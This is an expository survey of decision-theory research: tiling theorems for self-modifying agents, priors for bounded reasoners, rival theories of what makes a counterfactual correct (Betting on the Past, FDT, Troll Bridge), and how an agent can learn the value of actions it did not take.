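Demski and colleagues present their proofs as mathematical sketches. They call the limits on self-modification severe and expect to relax them, but not completely. An agent that learns from experience cannot find out whether a permanent change to itself was good, because it never reaches a point when it has seen all the consequences. They also assume that an agent's edits to itself always work. According to Demski's *Understanding Trust Project Update* (2026), a second paper, *Communication & Trust*, drops the special class of edits and gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. He calls it an incremental improvement.

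They regard faith in joint argmax as too strong an assumption. The agent need not know what its later self will choose, but it must either value that choice as accurately as if it did know, or overvalue it. They compare this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before finding the move, and they concede that the assumption comes close to violating the Vingean principle. The proof also takes expectations of other expectations, so the agent must assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. Christiano and colleagues have a framework that allows this without contradiction, but no computer could run it.

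The proof also needs a conditional expectation for every action. An agent has no such expectation for an action it is certain never to take, and the usual remedy is to have it explore. But exploration breaks the argument in *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, an earlier attempt at a proof about argmax agents, because an exploring agent does not always take the action with the highest score. The third theorem has the same difficulty, since it requires the agent to be certain that it will always take the highest-scoring action. To have a conditional expectation for every action, the agent must therefore be unsure which one scores highest.

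Fine-grained fairness may be the hardest assumption to defend outside idealised problems. A correspondent of Demski's objected that an early edit and the later choice it replaces can be evidence of different things. A person who programs an AI system to act in a certain way is probably making much the same choice as other people. If the system makes the choice itself a thousand years later, its choice may be better evidence about other advanced AI systems. Newcomb's Soda has this structure, because picking vanilla suggests that the agent drank the wrong soda, while an edit made before the trial does not. Demski grants that the assumption is a big one, but he thinks a tiling theorem has to suppose that the environment responds only to what an agent does, not to when or how it decided. He expects any theory better than UDT to need a similar assumption.

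### A prior for an agent that is still calculating

All three theorems take the prior as given. For an agent with limited computing power, Demski and colleagues would like to use a logical inductor's beliefs as the prior, but its early beliefs can be almost anything because it has had no time to compute. A UDT agent that held to them would carry out commitments based on arbitrary beliefs.

They illustrate what they want instead with a biased coin. In this version of counterfactual mugging, every possible bias is equally likely to begin with, and the agent sees some practice tosses before the one that counts. If the predictor asks only what the agent would do after those particular practice tosses, UDT recommends using them to estimate the bias. Paying is worthwhile if the estimated chance of heads, h, satisfies

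−10h + 100(1 − h) > 0

or h below 10/11. An agent that estimates 95% should therefore refuse. But suppose that, after tails, the predictor pays out with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of paying, across all the practice tosses it might have seen. UDT then recommends treating the coin as fair and paying whatever the practice tosses showed.

So a UDT agent does learn from an observation when its response affects only the cases in which it makes that observation. Demski and colleagues hope that an agent could learn from the results of its own calculations in the same way, and so recover from bad initial beliefs. They do not yet know how to define those results as observations. An agent's beliefs change as it thinks, even when it sees nothing new, so they propose to count its entire state of belief as the observation. But a sentence listing every price in a logical inductor's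 market is far longer than any the market has priced so far, so the inductor has no sensible probability for it.

In unpublished work, Eisenstat modified logical induction to give such long sentences probabilities, so that each change of belief is an ordinary Bayesian update. His conditions still allow an inductor to be certain that its prices will never change, even though they do. Martín Soto suggested also requiring an inductor that believes a general statement to believe its instances, including the very long ones. Demski and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that a few more conditions of this sort would allow a version of UDT 1.0 that tiles without knowing all the consequences of its beliefs.

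## What could make a counterfactual correct

The tiling theorems show when an agent would keep its method of scoring actions, but an agent can keep a method that gives wrong scores. Suppose the buyer in the Adversarial Offer buys box B2, finds it empty, and then sees $3 in B1. He says he would have made $2 by buying B1. The seller answers that if he had been going to buy B1, she would have left it empty. The contents of the boxes can't settle who is right, because both claims are about a purchase that never happened.

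A counterfactual might be correct because of the causal structure of the world or the logic of the agent's decision procedure. It might express only what the agent can infer from learning that it takes the action. Or it might be a matter of opinion, as long as the agent's opinions fit together in certain ways.

### What the action does not influence

Lewis and the philosopher Robert Stalnaker explained counterfactuals using possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been. "If A had happened, O would have happened" is true if O happens in the worlds most like ours in which A happens. Lewis added that the most similar worlds share our history until just before the action, then depart from it slightly so that the action happens, and follow the usual laws afterwards. The computer scientist Judea Pearl gets much the same results by setting the action directly in a system of equations.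 Both methods leave yesterday's prediction unchanged, so the buyer is right and the seller is wrong.

Everyday judgments support this view. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment adapts an example from the philosopher Dorothy Edgington in which someone turns down lottery ticket 17 just before a random draw, and 17 wins. It seems true that she would have won if she had bought it. But if the company had used a different machine of the same type, 17 might not have won. People hold the result fixed when they imagine her buying the ticket, even though the draw is random and comes after her refusal, but not when they imagine a different machine. The obvious explanation is that buying a ticket has no influence on the draw, whereas changing the machine does.

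### Betting on the Past

Ahmed's Betting on the Past puts this view under strain. The agent is certain that determinism is true, meaning that the state of the universe at any time, together with the laws of nature, settles everything that happens later. It can raise its arm or keep it down. Let P be the statement that yesterday's state of the universe and the laws made it inevitable that the arm would stay down. Each action is a bet on P:

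| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Keep it down | $1 | −$10 |

The agent can't influence yesterday or the laws, so its causal expectations use the same probability q for P in both rows:

U(raise) = 10q − (1 − q) = 11q − 1

U(keep down) = q − 10(1 − q) = 11q − 10

Raising the arm is $9 better at every value of q, so CDT recommends it. But P is false if the arm goes up and true if it stays down, so the conditional expectation is a $1 loss for raising it and a $1 gain for keeping it down. Ahmed and Kment both think the agent should keep it down.

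The payoffs match those of a Newcomb's problem with $9 in the transparent box, $11 or nothing in the opaque one, and a $10 entry fee. Keeping the arm down corresponds to taking one box. In most versions of Newcomb's problem, though, the predictor can make a mistake, so an occasional two-boxer collects both prizes. Nobody can collect the $10 here, because that would take an action that the past and the laws rule out.

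In *Decision-making under determinism*, Schwarz attributes the problem to a conflict between two things that causalists want to hold fixed, the past and the laws. The agent controls neither, but together they determine what the agent does, so if its action is to vary, one of them has to vary too. Lewis varies the laws, so that a different choice would have involved a tiny violation of the actual laws. The philosopher Cian Dorr keeps the laws and lets the past differ in microscopic detail, all the way back to the beginning. On Dorr's account, P depends on whether the arm goes up, and CDT recommends the winning bet, as Schwarz notes in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*.

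But Dorr's account also recommends a losing bet. Gallow (2021), in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, describes two parallel problems, one for Lewis's account and one for Dorr's. In the first, the agent is certain that there are no miracles, meaning violations of the actual laws. Bet *a* pays $10 if there is no miracle and nothing if there is. Bet *b* pays $1 if there is no miracle and $11 if there is. By Lewis's rule, an agent that takes *a* gets $10 but thinks that taking *b* would have involved a miracle and paid $11. An agent that takes *b* gets $1 but thinks that taking *a* would have involved a miracle and paid nothing. So *b* looks $1 better in either case, although *a* always pays $10 and *b* always pays $1. In the second problem, the bets are on the initial state of the universe, which the agent knows, and Dorr's account recommends the $1 bet by the same reasoning.

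### Keeping both the past and the laws

Gallow argues that neither the initial state nor the absence of miracles would have been different. He uses causal models like Pearl's, and counts a counterfactual as true if some correct model yields it when an intervention sets the action. A correct model may contain only variables whose values could occur in any combination. In a model with only the choice and whether there is a miracle, the choice has no influence on miracles, so there would have been none if the agent had chosen differently. Similarly, in a model with only the choice and the initial state, the initial state would have been the same. No correct model can contain all three variables, because the actual initial state and the absence of miracles leave only one possible choice. Gallow therefore doesn't have to accept that both would have held together, and CDT recommends taking the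 $10 in both of his problems.

To get this result, Gallow gives up a natural rule of reasoning, that if two things would each have been true, so would whatever follows from them together. Schwarz illustrates the problem with this in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if there are no miracles, and another pays $1 if the initial state was the one the agent believes in. Gallow's theory recommends accepting each. But no correct model covers a single ticket that pays the sum of the two, so the theory gives no advice about it.

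Schwarz also describes a case in which the theory seems to give the agent influence over the past. Suppose the general form of the laws is known but leaves one number open. With the true value, a certain event happened and the agent doesn't bet that it didn't. With another value, the same initial state leads to a history in which the event never happened and the agent bets that it didn't. A model that includes only the general form of the laws counts as correct under the theory, and it implies that the event would not have happened if the agent had bet against it.

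Gallow's solution also seems not to change the verdict in Ahmed's original bet. The agent there doesn't know whether P is true, so P has some probability q, and raising the arm is still $9 better when the past is held fixed.

Kment changes the rule for supposing an action. The agent should hold fixed every fact that it knows its decision does not causally affect, and should evaluate each action by assuming that the action is compatible with all those facts. An agent who is certain of determinism knows that P is true exactly when the arm stays down. Neither action affects that connection, so the agent holds it fixed, which makes raising the arm worth −1 and keeping it down worth 1.

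When the agent is unsure about determinism, Kment's rule mixes the two standard theories. The agent uses EDT on the assumption that the past and the laws settle its action, uses CDT on the assumption that they don't, and averages the results according to how likely it thinks each assumption is. This gets Ahmed's case right, but it gives up more of CDT than it might seem to. In the standard Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, EDT puts one-boxing ahead by $979,000 and CDT puts two-boxing ahead by $1,000. If the predictor is equally accurate under both assumptions and c is the weight on determinism, one-boxing wins whenever

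979,000c > 1,000(1 − c)

or c above 1 in 980. Few people are that confident that physics leaves their choices open. Kment accepts that his account conflicts with the principle behind two-boxing, that one should prefer an action that does better whatever is in the box, and he argues for a restricted version of it.

The philosopher Melissa Fusco keeps the principle. She answers a dilemma that Elga (2022), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, built from Ahmed's cases. Let D be a set of deterministic laws that the agent thinks are probably true. In the first problem, the agent endorses D by raising its hand or denies D by keeping it down, and wins a prize if its answer is right. Surely it should raise its hand. The second problem is a version of Newcomb's. Let H be the statement that the universe began in a state from which D leads to the hand going up. The agent gets a large sum if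 H is true, plus a small bonus for keeping its hand down, so a causal decision theorist keeps it down.

Elga proves that no way of supposing actions supports both choices. R denotes the agent's probabilities supposing it raises its hand, and K denotes its probabilities supposing it keeps its hand down.

- Endorsing D is better only if R(D) > K(not D).
- Keeping the hand down is better, however small the bonus, only if K(H) ≥ R(H).
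- If the hand goes up, D can be true only if H is, so R(H) ≥ R(D).
- If the hand stays down, H can be true only if D is false, so K(not D) ≥ K(H).

The last three lines together give K(not D) ≥ R(D), which contradicts the first.

In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco (2023) rejects the assumption that the agent brings the same probabilities to both problems. She treats the laws as a very reliable predictor. As the agent deliberates and becomes surer of what it will do, it also learns what the laws predicted, just as the man in Damascus learns where Death is likely to be. Its deliberation leads to different probabilities in the two problems, so no single set of probabilities has to support both choices.

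This may save CDT from Elga's contradiction, but it doesn't change the verdict in Betting on the Past, which has the same structure as Elga's Newcomb problem. Raising the arm is $9 better for every value of q, so deliberation never makes keeping it down look better. A causalist can accept the certain loss of $1, as Fusco's defence allows, or give up the reasoning that also supports two-boxing, as Kment does.

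### Supposing that a program gives a different output

The seller can defend her claim that B1 would have been empty only if something other than causation connects her prediction to the buyer's choice. According to FDT, this connection is logical. Suppose two calculators of the same model, in different cities, are multiplying the same two numbers. Neither affects the other, but if their program gave a different answer, without a fault in either machine, both displays would change. If the seller predicts by running the buyer's decision procedure, her prediction depends on its output in the same way.

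This gives FDT a principled way to tell useful correlations from useless ones. The content of Newcomb's opaque box varies with the output of the agent's procedure because the predictor modelled that procedure, but the lesion in the smoking problem doesn't, since it was there before the agent reasoned. An FDT agent can therefore take one box in Newcomb's problem and smoke in the smoking problem.

A deterministic program's output for a given input is a mathematical fact, so supposing that it returns something else means supposing a mathematical falsehood. Yudkowsky and Soares give no method for working out what would follow from that, and they call this the main open question for their theory. Schwarz, who refereed their paper for a philosophy journal, thinks the gap is more serious than they suggest.

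Mathematicians reason from false suppositions when they prove a claim by showing that its denial leads to a contradiction. They accept whatever follows from the denial. But everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. Suppose FDT in fact recommends one-boxing. By this standard, if FDT had recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would have been empty, but it would also have contained a million dollars and, in Schwarz's example, a round square.

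FDT therefore has to stop some of these inferences, and Schwarz doubts that the agent's remaining beliefs would still obey the laws of probability. An agent that supposes a false output presumably stays certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic. Those axioms imply that the output is false, so the laws of probability require the agent to be certain of that too. If the agent's beliefs under the supposition break those laws, theorems that rely on them no longer apply. Yudkowsky and Soares had hoped to adapt one such theorem from Joyce, which derives expected utility maximisation from simpler conditions on preference.

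Schwarz also asks whether supposing that FDT recommends a different action in Newcomb's problem changes what it recommends in unrelated problems. If it does, the agent might choose an action in Newcomb's problem because of the benefits of acting differently in an unrelated one.

He suggests replacing the impossible supposition with an ordinary one, such as "I am the kind of agent who takes one box". Such agents exist, so the supposition doesn't contradict any mathematical fact. But we then have to specify what else is true of that kind of agent. In the cosmic ray example, the agents that go right mostly have damaged circuits.

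Causalists cannot easily reject all impossible suppositions. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, by Williamson and Sandgren, proposes two ways for CDT to handle deterministic laws, one of which adds impossible worlds to the standard account of counterfactuals. FDT, however, needs such worlds in every decision, and there is no agreed way to tell which are most like ours.

### Only what follows from the news

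Perhaps an agent can predict what an action would lead to by ordinary inference, with no special way of supposing the action. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski calls this the inferential theory and regards it as the core intuition behind EDT. The agent temporarily adds "I take this action" to what it knows and works out what follows. An agent that reasons with probabilities updates on the action as it would on any other information, and one that reasons with proofs adds the action as an axiom. The theory doesn't require any fact about what would have happened beyond these inferences.

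This avoids most of the difficulties described so far. Before it chooses, the agent doesn't know what it will do, so each action is possible as far as it can tell. It can consider each one without imagining a broken law of nature, a changed past or false arithmetic. In Betting on the Past, it notes that raising the arm means losing $1 and keeping it down means winning $1. Ahmed compares such choices to choosing between roads that were never joined, rather than between branches of a single road, as most people imagine.

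Causalists reply that an action can give an agent good news without making the agent better off. In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow gives an example in which an agent chooses between a left box and a right box with identical contents. If a perfect predictor expected the agent to take the left box, both contain $100. If the predictor expected the agent to take the right box, both contain $10. EDT values the left box at $100 and the right at $10, so an EDT agent would pay up to $90 to take the left box instead of the right.

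Suppose a friend can see that both boxes contain $100. To the friend, the agent is about to pay $50 for the left box when it could get the same $100 free from the right one. If both contain $10, paying is just as pointless. Gallow holds that the agent controls what it has reason to believe about the boxes, and mistakes this for control over their contents. An evidentialist can answer that agents who pay for the left box go home with $50, and those who take the right box go home with $10. This is the old disagreement about Newcomb's problem, but the example makes the drawback of the evidential answer easier to see, because both boxes hold the same amount.

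The inferential theory also can't be used to evaluate the alternatives after the agent has chosen. Once the agent knows that it took the left box, adding "I took the right box" to its knowledge produces a contradiction or requires dividing zero by zero. Yet people often ask afterwards what they should have done, and learn from the answer. Demski's main reason for thinking the theory wrong is Troll Bridge, where an agent that treats its own proofs about an action as evidence about that action refuses to cross a safe bridge.

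### Subjective counterfactuals with rules

Eisenstat responded to Troll Bridge by letting the agent's counterfactuals differ from its inferences, without first settling which counterfactuals are correct. Demski was sceptical for a long time because he wanted to know which ones were correct. He changed his mind by comparing the question with probability theory. Nobody could have worked out the laws of probability by first deciding what everyone should believe about the weather. The laws allow different beliefs and require only that they be consistent, so that the probabilities of rain and no rain add up to 1. In the subjective theory, the aim is likewise to find the rules that counterfactuals have to obey.

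Demski's basic rule concerns actions that the agent does take. Write C(O | a) for "if the agent took action a, O would happen". Then

C(O | a) and a together imply O.

If an agent believes that pressing a button would ring a bell, and it presses the button, the bell must ring for the belief to be correct. The agent can therefore test a counterfactual by making its condition true. Sjölander notes that statisticians call this requirement consistency. Gibbard and Harper stated a version of it in 1978: when someone performs an act, then of all the worlds in which she performs it, the one most like ours is our own.

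The rule places no direct limit on beliefs about actions the agent doesn't take. Gallow shows how much room this leaves. A fair coin is about to be tossed, and a bet that costs $50 pays $150 on heads. A trustworthy oracle has already seen the future and told the agent that the coin will land tails. If the agent bets, the rule requires it to expect what will really happen, a loss of $50. If it refuses, it can still believe that the coin would have had an even chance of landing heads, which makes the bet worth

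0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 50 = $25

So an agent that knows the coin will land tails can regret not having bet on heads. Gallow prevents this by adding the rule that facts which don't causally depend on the choice stay the same when the agent supposes a different one. The bet is then worth −$50 whether or not the agent takes it.

Demski's two versions of the theory differ in how many such rules they add. The permissive version has the basic rule and perhaps some others, but they are weak enough to let a reasonable agent take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The agent takes whichever action has the highest counterfactual score. It has no chicken rule or forced exploration, and tries an action that looks worse only when it expects the information to be worth more than what it gives up.

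The restrictive version adds enough rules to make the agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations converge over time, at least where the agent gets good feedback. The rules must still let the two differ in hypothetical arguments like the one in Troll Bridge. Eisenstat leaned towards the permissive version for some time, but decided it was too permissive because of Demski's Dutch book, which exploits any lasting difference between the two expectations.

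### Two hypotheses that agree about every action taken

Demski uses a repeated Newcomb's problem to show what the permissive version may never learn. In each round the transparent box contains $1, and the opaque box contains $10 if a perfect predictor expected the agent to take it alone. The agent considers two hypotheses about what its actions would bring. Let p be its probability, just before it acts, that it will take one box. The physical hypothesis holds the prediction fixed:

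C(one box) = 10p

C(both boxes) = 10p + 1

The logical hypothesis lets the prediction follow the action, so one box would bring $10 and both boxes $1.

| The agent | Physical: one box | Physical: both | Logical: one box | Logical: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is sure to take one box | $10 | $11 | $10 | $1 |
| Is undecided (p = 1/2) | $5 | $6 | $10 | $1 |
| Is sure to take both | $0 | $1 | $10 | $1 |

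When the agent is sure what it will do, the hypotheses make the same prediction about that action and differ only about the other action. An agent that mostly believes the physical hypothesis takes both boxes, expects $1 and gets $1. It keeps believing that taking one box would have paid nothing, and it never sees evidence against this. It also has no reason to take one box as an experiment, because both hypotheses predict the same result when the agent is sure to take one box.

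The undecided case looks more promising. The physical hypothesis predicts $5 for taking one box and $6 for taking both, but an agent that takes one box finds $10, and an agent that takes both finds $1. The logical hypothesis is right in both cases, so in a betting market like the one in logical induction, a trader who believes it should make money from those who don't.

Suppose the market prices follow the physical hypothesis. The trader buys a share for $5 that pays whatever taking one box would bring, and sells a share for $6 that pays whatever taking both boxes would bring. Suppose the agent then takes one box and finds $10. The trader has gained $5 on the first share, but the second is still open. Most traders still hold the prediction fixed and now know that the opaque box was full, so they value taking both boxes at $11, and the trader has lost $5 on the second share.

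| The agent takes | Share in one box, bought at $5 | Share in both boxes, sold at $6 | Total | Total if the untaken action's bet is refunded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box | +$5 | −$5 | $0 | +$5 |
| Both boxes | −$5 | +$5 | $0 | +$5 |

The totals in the fourth column are zero at every value of p. Whenever the trader is right about the action taken, the market moves against it by the same amount on the other action, and no later observation reverses that move. The physical hypothesis can therefore dominate forever, even though every agent that settles on one box gets $10 a round, compared with $1 for every agent that settles on both.

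The last column shows what would happen with the refundable bets that Demski proposed as a way past Troll Bridge. The trader would profit in every round, and the physical hypothesis would lose its influence on prices. Demski leaves open whether a cleverer strategy would profit the trader without refunds.

Eisenstat once suggested that the agent's belief might be reasonable. If the agent ever takes one box, it does so only as an experiment. Perhaps the predictor rewards experiments with $10 but would leave the opaque box empty for an agent that took one box for the money, and no experiment could rule this out. Demski grants that learning is impossible if the predictor really behaves like this, but he doesn't think this justifies a learning rule that protects the physical hypothesis in the ordinary case. He thinks an agent ought to be able to learn that a $10 bill is worth more than a $5 bill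 by taking each, and he worries that the same rule would interfere with this. He concedes that a permissive agent that happened to start with the right belief might do better than a restrictive one against such a predictor.

### What trials and feedback can settle

A randomised trial can give an objective answer about an untaken action once we specify what it randomises. In Newcomb's problem there are two obvious designs. Researchers could let the predictor fill the boxes and then toss a coin to decide what each participant takes. The coin is independent of the prediction, so people assigned both boxes would average $1,000 more than people assigned one. Or they could toss the coin first and train each participant to follow a fixed policy before a 99% accurate predictor examines them. One-boxers would then average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000.

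Both results would be facts that causalists and evidentialists could accept, but the two sides would still disagree about which trial resembles the position of an agent choosing for itself after the prediction. Sjölander's comparison of decision theories is of the second kind, since it concerns what would happen if a policy-maker could choose the theory that people follow. EDT does better than CDT if the change of theory raises the probability that the predictor expects one-boxing by more than the ratio of the smaller prize to the larger. With prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, that threshold is a tenth of a percentage point. CDT does better if the predictor looks only at things like age and education, which the change doesn't affect.

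A trial also measures averages, but an individual may want to know how smoking would affect them in particular. Suppose 60% of people would have a good life if they smoked and a bad one if they didn't, and the reverse is true for the other 40%. A large enough trial would show that 60% of people have a good life if they smoke, compared with 40% if they don't. Applying CDT to these averages would lead everyone to smoke. Sjölander points out that everyone could have a good life if they each knew which group they were in. But the trial can't by itself identify who is in which group, because nobody can be observed both smoking and not smoking.

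An agent can sometimes check directly what an untaken action would have yielded, provided nothing in the environment predicts the agent. The person who turned down ticket 17 can watch the draw. An investor can look up the price of a share she didn't buy, if her order would have been too small to move it. Demski expects that guaranteeing successful learning under the permissive theory will require three assumptions: no action does irreversible harm, the agent gets enough feedback about what it values, and its environment contains no Newcomb-like problems. In Newcomb-like problems, the payoffs depend on which action the agent takes, and experiments alone can't separate hypotheses that disagree about the actions it didn't take. BRIAs avoid this difficulty by leaving the rewards of untaken actions undefined.

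Demski also considers an AI system that gets feedback on its untaken actions from a person. The person would only need to comment on scores that looked badly wrong, and could warn the system about actions too dangerous to try. He notes that people are not very good at putting numbers on rewards, and are worse at estimating the total value of a choice's consequences. Saying whether they approve of an action is easier, but makes less use of the system's ability to plan. The feedback also depends on what the person believes about counterfactuals. If the system takes one box and finds $10, one supervisor would tell it that taking both boxes would have brought $11, while another would say $1.
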